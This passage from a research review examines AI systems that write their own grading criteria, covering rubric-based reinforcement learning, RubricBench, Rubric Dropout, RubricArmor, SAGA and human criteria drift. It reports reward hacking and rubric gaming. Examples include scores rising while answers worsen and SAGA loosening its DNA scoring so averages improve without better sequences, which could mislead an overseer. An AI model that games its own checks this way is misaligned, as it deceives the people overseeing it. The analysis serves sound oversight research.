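- A format score (weight 0.2), which depends on the number of criteria, *n*.

If a program can read the output, the format score is max(0, 1 − |*n* − 10|/5), where *n* is the number of criteria in the model's rubric. A rubric with ten criteria scores 1, one with eight scores 0.6, and one with five or fewer, or 15 or more, scores 0. The researchers chose this range because nearly all the reference rubrics had between 5 and 15 criteria. The score discourages short rubrics but not easy ones, since ten trivial criteria get full marks. A separately trained verifier checks the answer against both the reference rubric and the model's own, but it does not check whether the model's criteria are worth meeting.

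The researchers also trained versions with only one of the two rubric rewards. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model. The second column is the average score on three benchmarks that test whether a model follows instructions, such as writing entirely in capitals. The third is how often a separate judge picked the better answer when it used the model's rubrics.

| Rubric reward | Following instructions | Judge's accuracy with the model's rubrics |
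|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 53.22 | 71.74% |
| Reference rubrics only | 56.81 | 74.55% |
| Self-written rubrics only | 57.17 | 68.13% |
| Both | 57.88 | 73.63% |

Training on self-written rubrics alone worked about as well as training on reference rubrics, with a difference of 0.36 points, too small to favour either. However, training on self-written rubrics made the model's rubrics worse for judging other answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that these rubrics had become cues for the model's own writing, not better general standards. An improvement in a system's output is therefore not enough reason to trust the criteria it wrote.

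The model does not seem to have learned to write only trivial criteria, which would have given it a score close to 100% on its own rubrics. On one benchmark, its answers earned 69% of the available points, up from 59% before reinforcement learning. But the best results came after only about 90 steps, and models trained on majority votes took hundreds of steps to collapse, so longer training might have produced easier rubrics.

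### How model-written rubrics compare with human ones

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of rubrics more directly. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, choosing difficult cases. In some, the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one or had more impressive formatting. Two annotators wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their versions.

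Each judge model then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric. The results for four of the seven models were as follows.

| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

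All seven models judged more accurately with human rubrics than with their own, by 22 to 28 points. The test pairs were deliberately chosen to be misleading, so the low scores are worse than they would be on ordinary answers, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. Still, the comparison isolates the effect of the rubric well, because each judge model and its checking procedure stayed the same.

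More computation did not help much. GPT-4o-mini was slightly less accurate with 32 sampled rubrics than with four (46.8% against 48.0%), and repeated revision did not consistently improve its rubrics. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two human criteria per prompt to 85.3% with eight.

In one prompt, the user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing information. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred an answer with an invented rate of 3%.

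Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria from five rubric-writing methods with those from human annotators. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. The researchers call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, though some may be reasonable requirements that the annotators did not list.

Human rubrics did not eliminate errors either. Judges sometimes noticed that an answer had failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation.

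### Hiding criteria at random

Two methods are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly ignores some criteria at each training step, without changing the wording of the rubric. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that their scores are comparable, and always keeps at least three criteria. Tests use the full rubric.

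The method makes the reward for a shortcut less reliable, but does not lower it on average relative to the reward for other improvements. Suppose one answer has a 4-point advantage from a single criterion, and another has the same advantage from four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both advantages average 2 points. But the first is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion, though they present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

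The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier to train three sizes of Qwen3, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to measure progress on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the verifier's score kept rising to 72%. The next table shows the stronger judge's scores for this model, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

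| Criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Without dropout, the science score fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. The peaks were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical score than dropping none, and the smallest model gained nothing in medicine from dropping 50%. Each setting had only one training run.

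Repeated criteria weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. Block Dropout further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at all three model sizes. It could be especially useful for self-written rubrics, because a model could otherwise repeat an easy criterion in different words to make it less likely to be dropped.

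### Attacking the rubric before training

Ignoring criteria cannot supply one that nobody wrote. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the missing ones before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, begins with a model-written rubric and repeats four steps:

1. An attacker model writes a bad answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion.
2. The verifier checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect.
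3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The system keeps the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer model approves the new criteria.

For example, a rubric about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks, so the repair adds a check on the city's location. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

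Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the preferred answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 70.11% for rubrics written directly by the same model and 73.97% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, and to 72.80% when it wrote high-scoring answers without deliberate defects. The average number of criteria barely changed, so the improvement did not come from longer rubrics.

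The researchers also used the rubrics to train three models and evaluated each on five measures. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases, including all those that controlled for length or style. Some margins were small. On one length-controlled measure, the strongest of the three models won 42.43% of comparisons after training with RubricArmor and 42.15% with the next-best method.

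Most of this evidence depends on language models. One model played the attacker, the judge of defects, the repairer and the reviewer, so a defect it could not detect would probably remain after every round. GPT-4.1 judged the final answers, and the verifier in the repair process was a smaller model from the same family. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes by the judge of defects can end up in the revised rubric.

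RubricArmor is better suited to omissions, and Rubric Dropout to shortcuts that appear during training. A developer could use both, since RubricArmor changes the text of the criteria and Rubric Dropout changes which criteria count at each step. Both sets of experiments used rubrics that stayed fixed during training, so they do not show how well either method works when the model keeps rewriting its own rubric.

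### Rubrics that change during training

Fixed rubrics become less informative as a model improves, because more answers meet every criterion. *RARE* (2026) describes a method that replaces such criteria with checks for remaining differences between answers. It keeps the number of criteria and their maximum scores the same, so the reward always runs from 0 to 1. But a score of 0.8 late in training can reflect a harder test than the same score early on.

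Retiring a criterion can also remove a safeguard. For example, a criterion that penalizes recommending aspirin for a baby stops distinguishing between answers once none of them do so, and it may then seem redundant. If the system retires it and the model later starts recommending aspirin for babies, the model no longer loses points for it.

Systems that write new criteria during training need a way to judge those criteria. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, the model earns a reward for criteria that only some of its attempts meet, provided that meeting them correlates with a correct final answer. This checks the criteria against an external fact, but it works only when the correct answers are known.

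*EvoRubrics* covers tasks without known answers. Its rubric generator earns rewards for four things: separating the model's answers, covering varied topics, resembling a rubric prepared beforehand, and helping the model write answers that score better on that prepared rubric. The last two matter because a criterion can separate answers without measuring their quality. For example, if half the answers to a medical question happen to contain a number, "contains a number" separates them as well as any criterion could.

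The version without prepared rubrics lacks this protection. It has the model revise an answer using the new rubric, then measures the improvement with the same rubric. The criterion "contains a number" would also do well on this test, because a number is easy to add. Both versions reportedly improved the model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the gains could include tricks that work only on that judge.

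*EvoRubric* has stronger checks because its grader, its base rubrics and the model that vets new criteria stay fixed. The system therefore cannot retire any safeguard in the base rubrics. The vetting model is a copy of the model being trained, saved before training began, and it rejects criteria that are wrong, unsupported or redundant. The model being trained writes four candidate rubrics for each prompt, and the system favours those that rank the answers similarly to the others, although all four may share a bias.

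The evaluation used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from a different model family than both the grader and the trained model, and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives average scores across five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science.

| Training | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.30 | 54.53 |
| Fixed rubrics | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Evolving rubrics from a separate, untrained generator | 53.19 | 59.07 |
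| EvoRubric | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Changing the rubrics without training their generator gave almost no advantage over keeping them fixed. When the researchers let the model keep writing rubrics but stopped rewarding it for their quality, its HealthBench score fell by 3.55 points. Both results suggest that learning to write better rubrics accounts for much of the gain.

These results are more credible than those of *EvoRubrics* because the judge was independent, but at least some of the benchmarks, including HealthBench, also score answers with rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such scores can rise while the answers get worse overall. *EvoRubric* penalised very long outputs during training, and also had people audit the criteria and compare answers without knowing which system wrote them. Those comparisons are the more direct check on whether higher rubric scores meant better answers.

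## Discovery systems that write their own scoring functions

Some discovery systems write their criteria as computer code rather than as rubrics, and anyone can read and rerun that code. EvoAbstract writes programs that score how interesting a mathematical concept is, and SAGA writes scoring functions for designing drugs, materials and DNA sequences. Du and colleagues compare SAGA with ten other AI systems for science and list it as the only one that searches for objectives as well as solutions.

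Each system faced a test it could not rewrite. EvoAbstract's test was a fixed list of known mathematics, and SAGA's was a set of hidden metrics followed by laboratory experiments.

### Building a theory in FERMAT

Tsoukalas and colleagues created FERMAT, an environment in which a program builds a mathematical theory one step at a time. The theory is a graph of definitions, conjectures and theorems, with links that show what each item came from. At each step, the program can apply one of nine rules for making definitions, apply one of four rules for making conjectures, or send a conjecture to the automatic prover Z3.

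The simplest starting point contains only zero, equality and the successor function, which adds 1. Repeating the successor function gives addition, and repeating addition gives multiplication. A rule that introduces "there exists" then gives divisibility, since *x* divides *y* if there exists a *z* such that *x* × *z* = *y*.

Most sequences of rules produce nothing worthwhile, so the program needs a measure of interestingness to guide it. It scores every definition, picks some at random, favoring those with high scores, and tries a sample of rules on them. It then scores the results the same way to choose its next step.

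People wrote HR's measures by hand, and Tsoukalas and colleagues recreated five of them:

- Applicability: the share of known cases that are examples of the concept.
- Comprehensibility: 1 divided by the number of steps needed to construct the concept.
- Parsimony: 1 divided by the number of inputs and outputs.
- Productivity: the share of concepts in the theory that were built from this one.
- Novelty: how unusual the concept's set of examples is.

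The printed formula scores a concept's novelty as the share of all concepts that have the same examples. In a set of 100 concepts, one that shares its examples with nine others scores 0.10, while one with unique examples scores 0.01. The formula as printed therefore gives higher scores to less novel concepts. If the code contains the same reversal, that may partly explain why this measure performed about as badly as random choice.

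### Evolving a measure of interestingness

EvoAbstract replaces the handwritten measures with programs that a language model writes. The model sees some of the best programs so far and writes a new one. FERMAT then runs the new program in several timed episodes and counts how many items from a list of known mathematics it finds. The list for number theory has 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory textbook. A second list has 67 items about a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements.

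Every eight rounds, a language model also looks for useful pieces of code in the successful programs and stores them in a library. Later programs can use these pieces, which Tsoukalas and colleagues call abstractions. To test whether the library helped, they ran the search without it. That version is essentially the same as an earlier method, FunSearch.

The table shows the average number of listed items found per 60-second episode. The arithmetic start includes addition, multiplication and divisibility. The last two rows are averages over the best program from each of four runs.

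| Source of the measure | Simplest start | Arithmetic start | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Parsimony | 4.94 | 4.85 | 2.56 |
| Applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Equal mix of HR's measures | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o in one attempt, average of 64 | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
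| GPT-4o in one attempt, best of 64 | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

When started from arithmetic, EvoAbstract's programs found almost three times as many items as the best handwritten measure. EvoAbstract also did much better than GPT-4o's best program (23.98 against 9.45), which is the fairest comparison because the evolutionary methods also report their best. The evolutionary methods used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, so the gain probably came from repeated feedback rather than a more capable model.

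The library of abstractions has no clear benefit. EvoAbstract's four runs from the arithmetic start had a standard deviation of 10.50, so its lead of 1.57 over FunSearch could easily be chance. From the other two starts, EvoAbstract improved faster at first but levelled off sooner and finished behind. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute this to "lock-in", in which the model keeps reusing old abstractions and stops producing varied programs. The published algorithm only adds to the library, which would make lock-in more likely. But the final gaps are also small compared with the variation between runs, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

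### What readable code shows an auditor

Tsoukalas and colleagues chose to evolve programs partly because people can read them. Their best EvoAbstract program for the simplest start is a weighted combination of ten parts with names such as "influence", "uniqueness" and "example balance". An auditor can check whether each part does what its name suggests.

The uniqueness score never compares a concept with any other. It takes the concept's examples, removes any that are also non-examples, and divides the number left by one more than the number of examples. Nothing can be both an example and a non-example of the same concept, so the removal step has no effect, and a concept with *n* examples scores *n*/(*n* + 1).

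Example balance is the number of examples divided by one more than the number of non-examples. The table shows the results of both formulas for properties of the integers from 1 to 100.

| Property | Examples | Non-examples | "Uniqueness" | "Example balance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equals itself | 100 | 0 | 0.99 | 100.00 |
| is even | 50 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| is prime | 25 | 75 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
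| is divisible by 4 | 25 | 75 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| is 37 | 1 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

In a plain weighted sum, example balance would add 5 points to the score of "equals itself" despite its weight of only 0.05, while uniqueness, with a weight of 0.1, could never add more than 0.1. The paper describes the function that combines the parts as a weighted sum but leaves out its code. An auditor would need that code to know whether the function caps large values.

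The program also suggests why the concept "equals" scored too highly. The influence score, which has the largest weight, counts a concept's ancestors and descendants and divides by the size of the theory plus one. Suppose a theory has 199 concepts and conjectures, and 120 of them descend from "equals". Its influence is 120/200, or 0.60, while a new concept with four ancestors and no descendants scores 0.02. The search then builds on "equals" more often, which gives it more descendants and raises its score again. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the influence score and checking whether the excess of redundant statements disappears.

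If an error occurs anywhere in the calculation, the program gives the concept a score of 0. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell a fault in the code from a judgment that the concept is dull.

Readable code makes such checks possible, but someone still has to do them. A language model also wrote the names and comments, and an auditor who trusted them would think the program measures uniqueness.

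### What rediscovery leaves untested

EvoAbstract cannot change the list of known mathematics, so the list serves the same purpose as the unchanged rules for value in Wiggins's test. But the same list guides the evolution of the programs and is used to grade them at the end, so it is not an outside check.

Researchers could make the test more independent by hiding part of the list during evolution and counting only the hidden items afterwards. They could also evolve a program on number theory and test it on the finite field. Success would suggest that the program had learned something general about fruitful concepts, not just how to reach the contents of one textbook.

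Even then, the test would cover only mathematics that people already value. A new and important concept would earn zero reward, just like a useless one, because neither is on the list. AM's exploration of numbers with unusually many divisors would have earned nothing unless someone had thought to list them.

The counts should also be read with care because Tsoukalas and colleagues deliberately listed some concepts more than once, to give credit for different ways of reaching the same idea. For example, a program can define "is even" as divisible by two or as double some other number. The time limit also matters, because a program can try more steps if it favours concepts that Z3 handles quickly.

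The best programs found primality when they started from arithmetic, but by then the theory had grown so large that useful steps involving primes were hard to find. They also struggled to find the listed conjectures. The evolved measures are clearly better than HR's at reaching elementary definitions, but the experiment gives little evidence that they could recognise a promising new theory.

People also limited what the measures could express. The language model could use 17 features of a concept, such as its depth, its examples and whether the prover had settled it. None described a proof's content or length, so no evolved program could use the ratio of proof length to statement length that Gangloff tested on Mathlib.

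### One antibiotic run

SAGA's criteria change during a run, whereas EvoAbstract evolves its measures over many separate runs. SAGA divides the work between four modules. The planner proposes objectives, the implementer turns them into scoring code, and the optimiser searches for candidates that score well. The analyser examines the results, recommends changes and can stop the run.

In the antibiotic task, people supplied five starting objectives: high predicted activity against bacteria, low predicted toxicity, novelty, no familiar antibiotic structures, and similarity to compounds that suppliers can make. The optimiser used a language model to combine and alter molecules and kept 120 of them in each generation.

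In the published autopilot history, the first round raised average predicted activity from 0.0008 to 0.1051 on a scale from 0 to 1. The analyser also found that the molecules had become larger and more complex, and that the more active ones tended to be less like usable drugs. The system changed its criteria as follows.

| Criterion revision | Reason |
|---|---|
| Add a standard drug-likeness score and a limit on molecular weight | Molecules were becoming larger and more complex |
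| Add penalties for complexity to the drug-likeness score | Average drug-likeness had still fallen by 0.054 |
| Add a score for metabolic stability | 80% of the high-activity molecules contained primary amines and 40% contained morpholine rings, which the body may break down quickly |

The metabolic stability score starts at 1 and loses 0.15 for each primary aliphatic amine, 0.12 for each morpholine ring, 0.18 for each phenol and 0.10 for each aldehyde or ketone of a certain type. The optimiser multiplies all the objective scores together, so a new objective can change which molecule wins. Suppose two molecules differ only in activity and stability:

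| Molecule | Activity | Stability | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with one amine and one morpholine ring | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| B, with neither | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The revision moves molecule B ahead of molecule A. The change has a sensible chemical reason, and Du and colleagues report that an expert later confirmed that the stability score was correct. But the score is a proxy that covers only four chemical groups. The optimiser could raise it by replacing a morpholine ring with another unstable group that isn't one of the four.

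Du and colleagues also ran the optimiser alone with the starting objectives. It raised predicted activity but produced molecules with much lower drug-likeness, while the full system balanced the two. This is good evidence that the new objectives changed the search in the intended direction, but weaker evidence that a system has to discover such objectives for itself, because a chemist could have included drug-likeness from the start.

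### What people approve

SAGA's three modes give people different decisions to make.

| Mode | What people review during the run | What the system decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Co-pilot | The planner's objectives and the analyser's report | How to write the scoring code and search for candidates |
| Semi-pilot | The analyser's report | Objectives, scoring code and search |
| Autopilot | Nothing | Everything after the initial instructions |

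In the co-pilot history, a scientist thought that some of the ten best molecules from the first round would be hard to make. The scientist asked for a standard score of how easy a molecule is to synthesise, and the planner added it. In the semi-pilot history, the scientist asked only for higher antibacterial activity. The planner gave activity more weight but also added a drug-likeness objective and a size limit.

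The requested increase in weight might not change the ranking. The description of the antibiotic optimiser mentions only a simple product of scores, and multiplying one score in a product by a constant changes every total by the same factor. The weight would have an effect if the code used it as an exponent, for example. A scientist who approved the new weight would have to inspect the code or compare the rankings to know whether it did anything.

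The report that people review can also contain criteria that the system set itself. In co-pilot mode, the analyser reported that only 8 of the 120 molecules met "all quality criteria", but it had invented those criteria. A person who judges progress by that figure is relying on the system's standard, even though this mode gives people the most control.

More human involvement did not consistently produce better results.

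| Task | Comparison between modes |
|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Similar results in all three |
| DNA that is active in liver cells | Expert comments improved some biological measures, but autopilot matched the other modes on specificity and did better on diversity and stability |
| Very hard materials | Autopilot did about as well as the others on all five measures |
| Chemical separation processes | Results for individual objectives varied more with less human involvement |

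For antibiotics, all three modes produced much the same objectives, and those added after the first round did little to improve the molecules. Du and colleagues conclude that SAGA finds the important objectives early. Another possible reason is that people had already described most of them in the written instructions, which were to seek high activity, low toxicity, novelty, suitable molecular weight and good drug-likeness, and to avoid problematic structures. Even in autopilot mode, where people take no part in the rounds of revision, they still choose the goal.

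Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, expect scientists who work with autonomous agents to set goals and validate discoveries instead of carrying out each step. In SAGA's autopilot mode, scientists do both, but only before and after the run. The comparison of modes therefore tests whether extra human comments improve results when the instructions are already good, but not whether human approval would catch a harmful or self-serving revision, because no mode deliberately included one.

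### Revisions that make a test easier

The semi-pilot history for the DNA task shows how hard such a revision might be to spot. The goal was to design 200-letter sequences that switch genes on in a line of liver cells but not in other cells. In the second round, SAGA scored each sequence for patterns that liver proteins bind to and penalised features that could make it unstable. In the third round, it revised both criteria.

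For the binding patterns, SAGA relaxed the statistical cut-off for counting a match from 0.0001 to 0.001, because too many sequences were scoring zero. For stability, the original penalty was

penalty = |GC − 0.45| + 0.2 × max(0, *L* − 5)

where GC is the share of the letters G and C, and *L* is the length of the longest run of a single letter. The new version subtracts 0.15 from this penalty and treats any negative result as zero.

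Suppose a sequence has a GC share of 0.55 and its longest run is five letters. Its penalty falls from 0.10 to 0 although the sequence has not changed. Its score for binding patterns stays the same or rises, because the lower cut-off admits more matches and gives each more credit. An overseer who compared average scores between rounds could mistake these scoring changes for better DNA.

Both revisions have reasonable explanations. A score that is zero for most candidates gives the search little guidance, and small departures from the ideal GC share may not matter. The scientist's recorded response was "Looks good". The history does not show whether the scientist rescored the earlier sequences under the new rules, which would have shown whether any increase in scores came from better sequences or from more lenient scoring.

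An auditor could still make this check, because SAGA saves every candidate, every set of objectives, the analyser's reports and the scoring code at the end of a run. The published commentary is less reliable than these records. The introductions to the semi-pilot and autopilot antibiotic histories are swapped, so a reader who relied on them would think a scientist had commented on the autopilot run.

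### How hidden the hidden metrics were

Hiding the evaluation metrics from SAGA stops it from writing an objective to match a known test or aiming just above a pass mark. The metrics are still not independent of the objectives, because the same people wrote the instructions and chose the tests.

The antibiotic task had 11 hidden metrics, and chemists set the pass mark for each. Four of them matched SAGA's starting objectives: activity, toxicity, novelty and familiar antibiotic structures. By its second round, the co-pilot run had added objectives for ease of synthesis, drug-likeness, molecular weight and one set of problematic structures, which also matched hidden metrics. A high pass rate is therefore partly a result of SAGA optimising what it was already measuring.

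The predicted activity score is the most important overlap between the starting objective and the hidden metric. The descriptions of both refer to the same kind of model trained on the same kind of screening data. If the model wrongly rates a molecule as active, the optimiser can exploit the mistake and the hidden metric will repeat it.

A metric that differs from the objective is not necessarily better. For DNA stability, SAGA's own objective favoured a GC share near 0.45, while the hidden metric gave higher scores for more G and C. A sequence of only G and C would get full marks on the hidden metric, although Du and colleagues say they want to avoid extreme compositions. Here, the self-generated criterion appears closer to what they wanted than the test they chose.

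Du and colleagues also checked the implementer's code directly. They asked the implementer to write five scoring functions that already had human versions, then compared each pair on randomly chosen molecules. The scores agreed closely, which is useful evidence that the code follows the stated criteria, at least when those criteria are familiar. But a test on random molecules is weaker evidence about the unusual molecules that an optimiser finds after thousands of attempts, and a newly invented scoring function has no human version for comparison.

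In a further test, REINVENT4, an existing program for designing molecules, produced better results on the same hidden metrics when given the final autopilot objectives. This suggests that the objectives were useful even without SAGA's own optimiser.

### Testing the antibiotics

The laboratory tested 28 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli*. Most were probably not the exact molecules SAGA had designed, because the researchers searched suppliers' collections for compounds similar to the designs that passed the hidden metrics. They then repeated the scoring on these compounds, and a human expert chose which ones to order. The experiment therefore tested this whole process rather than SAGA alone.

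Four compounds reduced bacterial growth by more than 80% at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with polymyxin B nonapeptide, a substance that weakens the bacteria's outer membrane. One of the four also worked at 16 micrograms per millilitre, while the other three worked only at 128. Of the four, only compound 8 had little toxicity in two types of human cell at the concentration needed to stop the bacteria.

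Compound 8 also differed greatly in structure from known antibiotics. Its similarity to them was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a structure usually counts as new below 0.4. Du and colleagues present it as a starting point, not a drug, and say it needs to be more potent and better at entering bacteria. Laboratory work showed the importance of entering bacteria, which neither the starting objectives nor the hidden metrics measured directly.

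Four successes in 28 is a hit rate of 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 33%. One of the 28 compounds had both activity and low toxicity, and the interval for that rate is about 0.1% to 18%. These estimates hold only if the compounds are a random sample of what the process would produce, which is doubtful because an expert picked them.

A larger problem is the lack of a control group. To test whether revising the objectives improved the hit rate, researchers would need to select and test molecules from the fixed-objective optimiser in the same way. If the true hit rates were 14% with revision and 7% without it, each group would need about 300 compounds for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty-eight compounds are enough to show that the process can find an active and unusual molecule, but not that self-generated criteria made such finds more likely.

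There is also some doubt about which bacterium the computer experiment targeted. Its description names *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, but the laboratory test used *E. coli*. If the activity model was trained mainly on data from *K. pneumoniae*, the laboratory test would have been harder than intended.

### Testing the nanobodies and their scoring function

SAGA designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system. The researchers tested 24 of them, and three bound PD-L1, with dissociation constants between 300 and 400 nanomolar (lower values mean tighter binding). The hit rate was 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 32%.

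Du and colleagues also used this experiment to test the criterion itself, by checking whether the scores could separate the three binders from the 21 other designs. No single metric did so at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, but SAGA's composite score did, with *p* = 0.03.

The test uses only the designs' ranks. If the binders came 2nd, 4th and 7th out of 24, for example, an exact two-sided version of the test would give *p* = 0.03. If the lowest-ranked binder had come 10th instead, *p* would be 0.07. The result therefore depends on exactly where a few molecules rank.

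The composite's significant result is also one of many comparisons, since the researchers tested each separate metric too. It does not prove that the composite is better than the best single metric, which may have fallen just short of significance. Testing that would require comparing the two rankings directly. In the composite's favour, SAGA developed it while designing the candidates, before the laboratory results could influence it.

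People supplied most of the components of the composite that Du and colleagues describe as autonomously constructed. They gave SAGA a list of standard metrics and instructed it to keep eight objectives in every round. In the co-pilot run, a scientist also chose two new metrics and their weights.

The same caution applies to the best binder's unusual shape. Computer models predict that one of its binding loops forms a helix, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that SAGA can explore beyond conventional designs. But in the co-pilot run a scientist had required such a helix, and in the semi-pilot run the planner added the same requirement after a scientist asked for a more stable loop. Whether the helix was a person's idea or the system's depends on which run produced the molecule.

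A stronger test of the scoring function would fix the composite in advance and use it to rank a new batch of designs. The batch should include some with low scores, because testing only high-scoring designs reveals little about whether low-scoring ones fail. The people who measure binding should not know the scores.

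## Studies of the people who judge

A laboratory can test whether a molecule binds to its target, but no instrument measures whether a theorem is interesting or a research idea is worth pursuing, so the outside check on those qualities is usually a person's opinion. Such opinions can check an AI system's criteria only if each person would give much the same verdict a month later and competent people broadly agree with one another.

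### How people discover their criteria

The term "criteria drift" comes from Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They built EvalGen, a tool for developers who need automatic tests of a language model's output. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to.
2. GPT-4 writes several pass-or-fail tests for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a language-model judge.
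3. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the test that best matches those marks.

The researchers tried EvalGen on two sets of outputs that they had graded in full. On product descriptions, its four tests caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine tests from a fully automatic system caught 49%. Both systems also rejected 39% of the good outputs. On information extracted from medical calls, both caught only 33% of the bad outputs.

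Nine practitioners who had built language-model products then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. Most tested a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. They worked out the criteria they needed for grading the outputs by grading them.

Some participants added criteria when an output failed in a way they had not foreseen, and some reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first failed any output containing one that wasn't. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant was unsure whether the model should be allowed to list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

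The study shows that criteria drift happens but does not measure how large or common it is. Shankar and colleagues suspect that more time would not have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to whatever the model produced, but nobody in the study graded for long enough to test this. They compare the process to the way courts keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive.

### When outputs shape the standard

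Criteria drift is often useful. In SAGA's co-pilot mode, for example, a scientist saw some molecules that looked difficult to make and only then asked for a measure of how easy molecules are to make. But drift creates a problem for methods such as SPECS, in which evaluators state their standards before testing. It also complicates oversight, because the system under review supplies the examples from which its judges learn what to expect.

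Suppose a model produces ten lists of three entities each. Four lists contain only proper nouns, four contain two proper nouns, and two contain one. Four lists pass if every entity must be a proper noun, and eight pass if only most must be. Relaxing the rule doubles the pass rate without changing the lists. The pass rate does not show whether the original rule was too strict or the graders became used to a fault.

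A system that suggests criteria can also influence which criteria its judges consider. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well EvalGen's suggestions matched what they wanted. Participants usually deleted a few suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own. The suggestions may have been good, or the list may have narrowed what people thought of. The study cannot separate these explanations because all nine participants used the suggestions at some point.

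As with revised scoring code, an overseer can apply both versions of the criterion to the same old outputs, ideally with graders who have not seen the newer outputs.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) later measured changes in human standards on a much larger scale in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. Visitors can prefer either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The votes dated from May 2023 to August 2024 and covered only pairs of models whose versions never changed.

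On average, 17.1% of these votes were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise also appeared in narrower comparisons.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair | 1.71 points |
| Votes by the same voter over time | 1.90 points |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |
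| Pairs with votes spanning at least six months | 1.10 points |

The rise also appears within individual voters, so a changing mix of visitors cannot fully explain it, although the data identify voters only by network address.

People's preferences between the two models were steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. These results can both hold if voters reject both answers when the better one falls below some threshold. Suppose two answers have qualities of 0.6 and 0.5. If a voter's threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the voter will start rejecting both answers but still think the first is better.

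This is criteria drift only if seeing other outputs caused the change. That is plausible because better models kept arriving. But the average strength of the models on the site rose almost perfectly steadily over time, so the data cannot separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over the same months. Voters may also have kept the same threshold but become better at spotting flaws.

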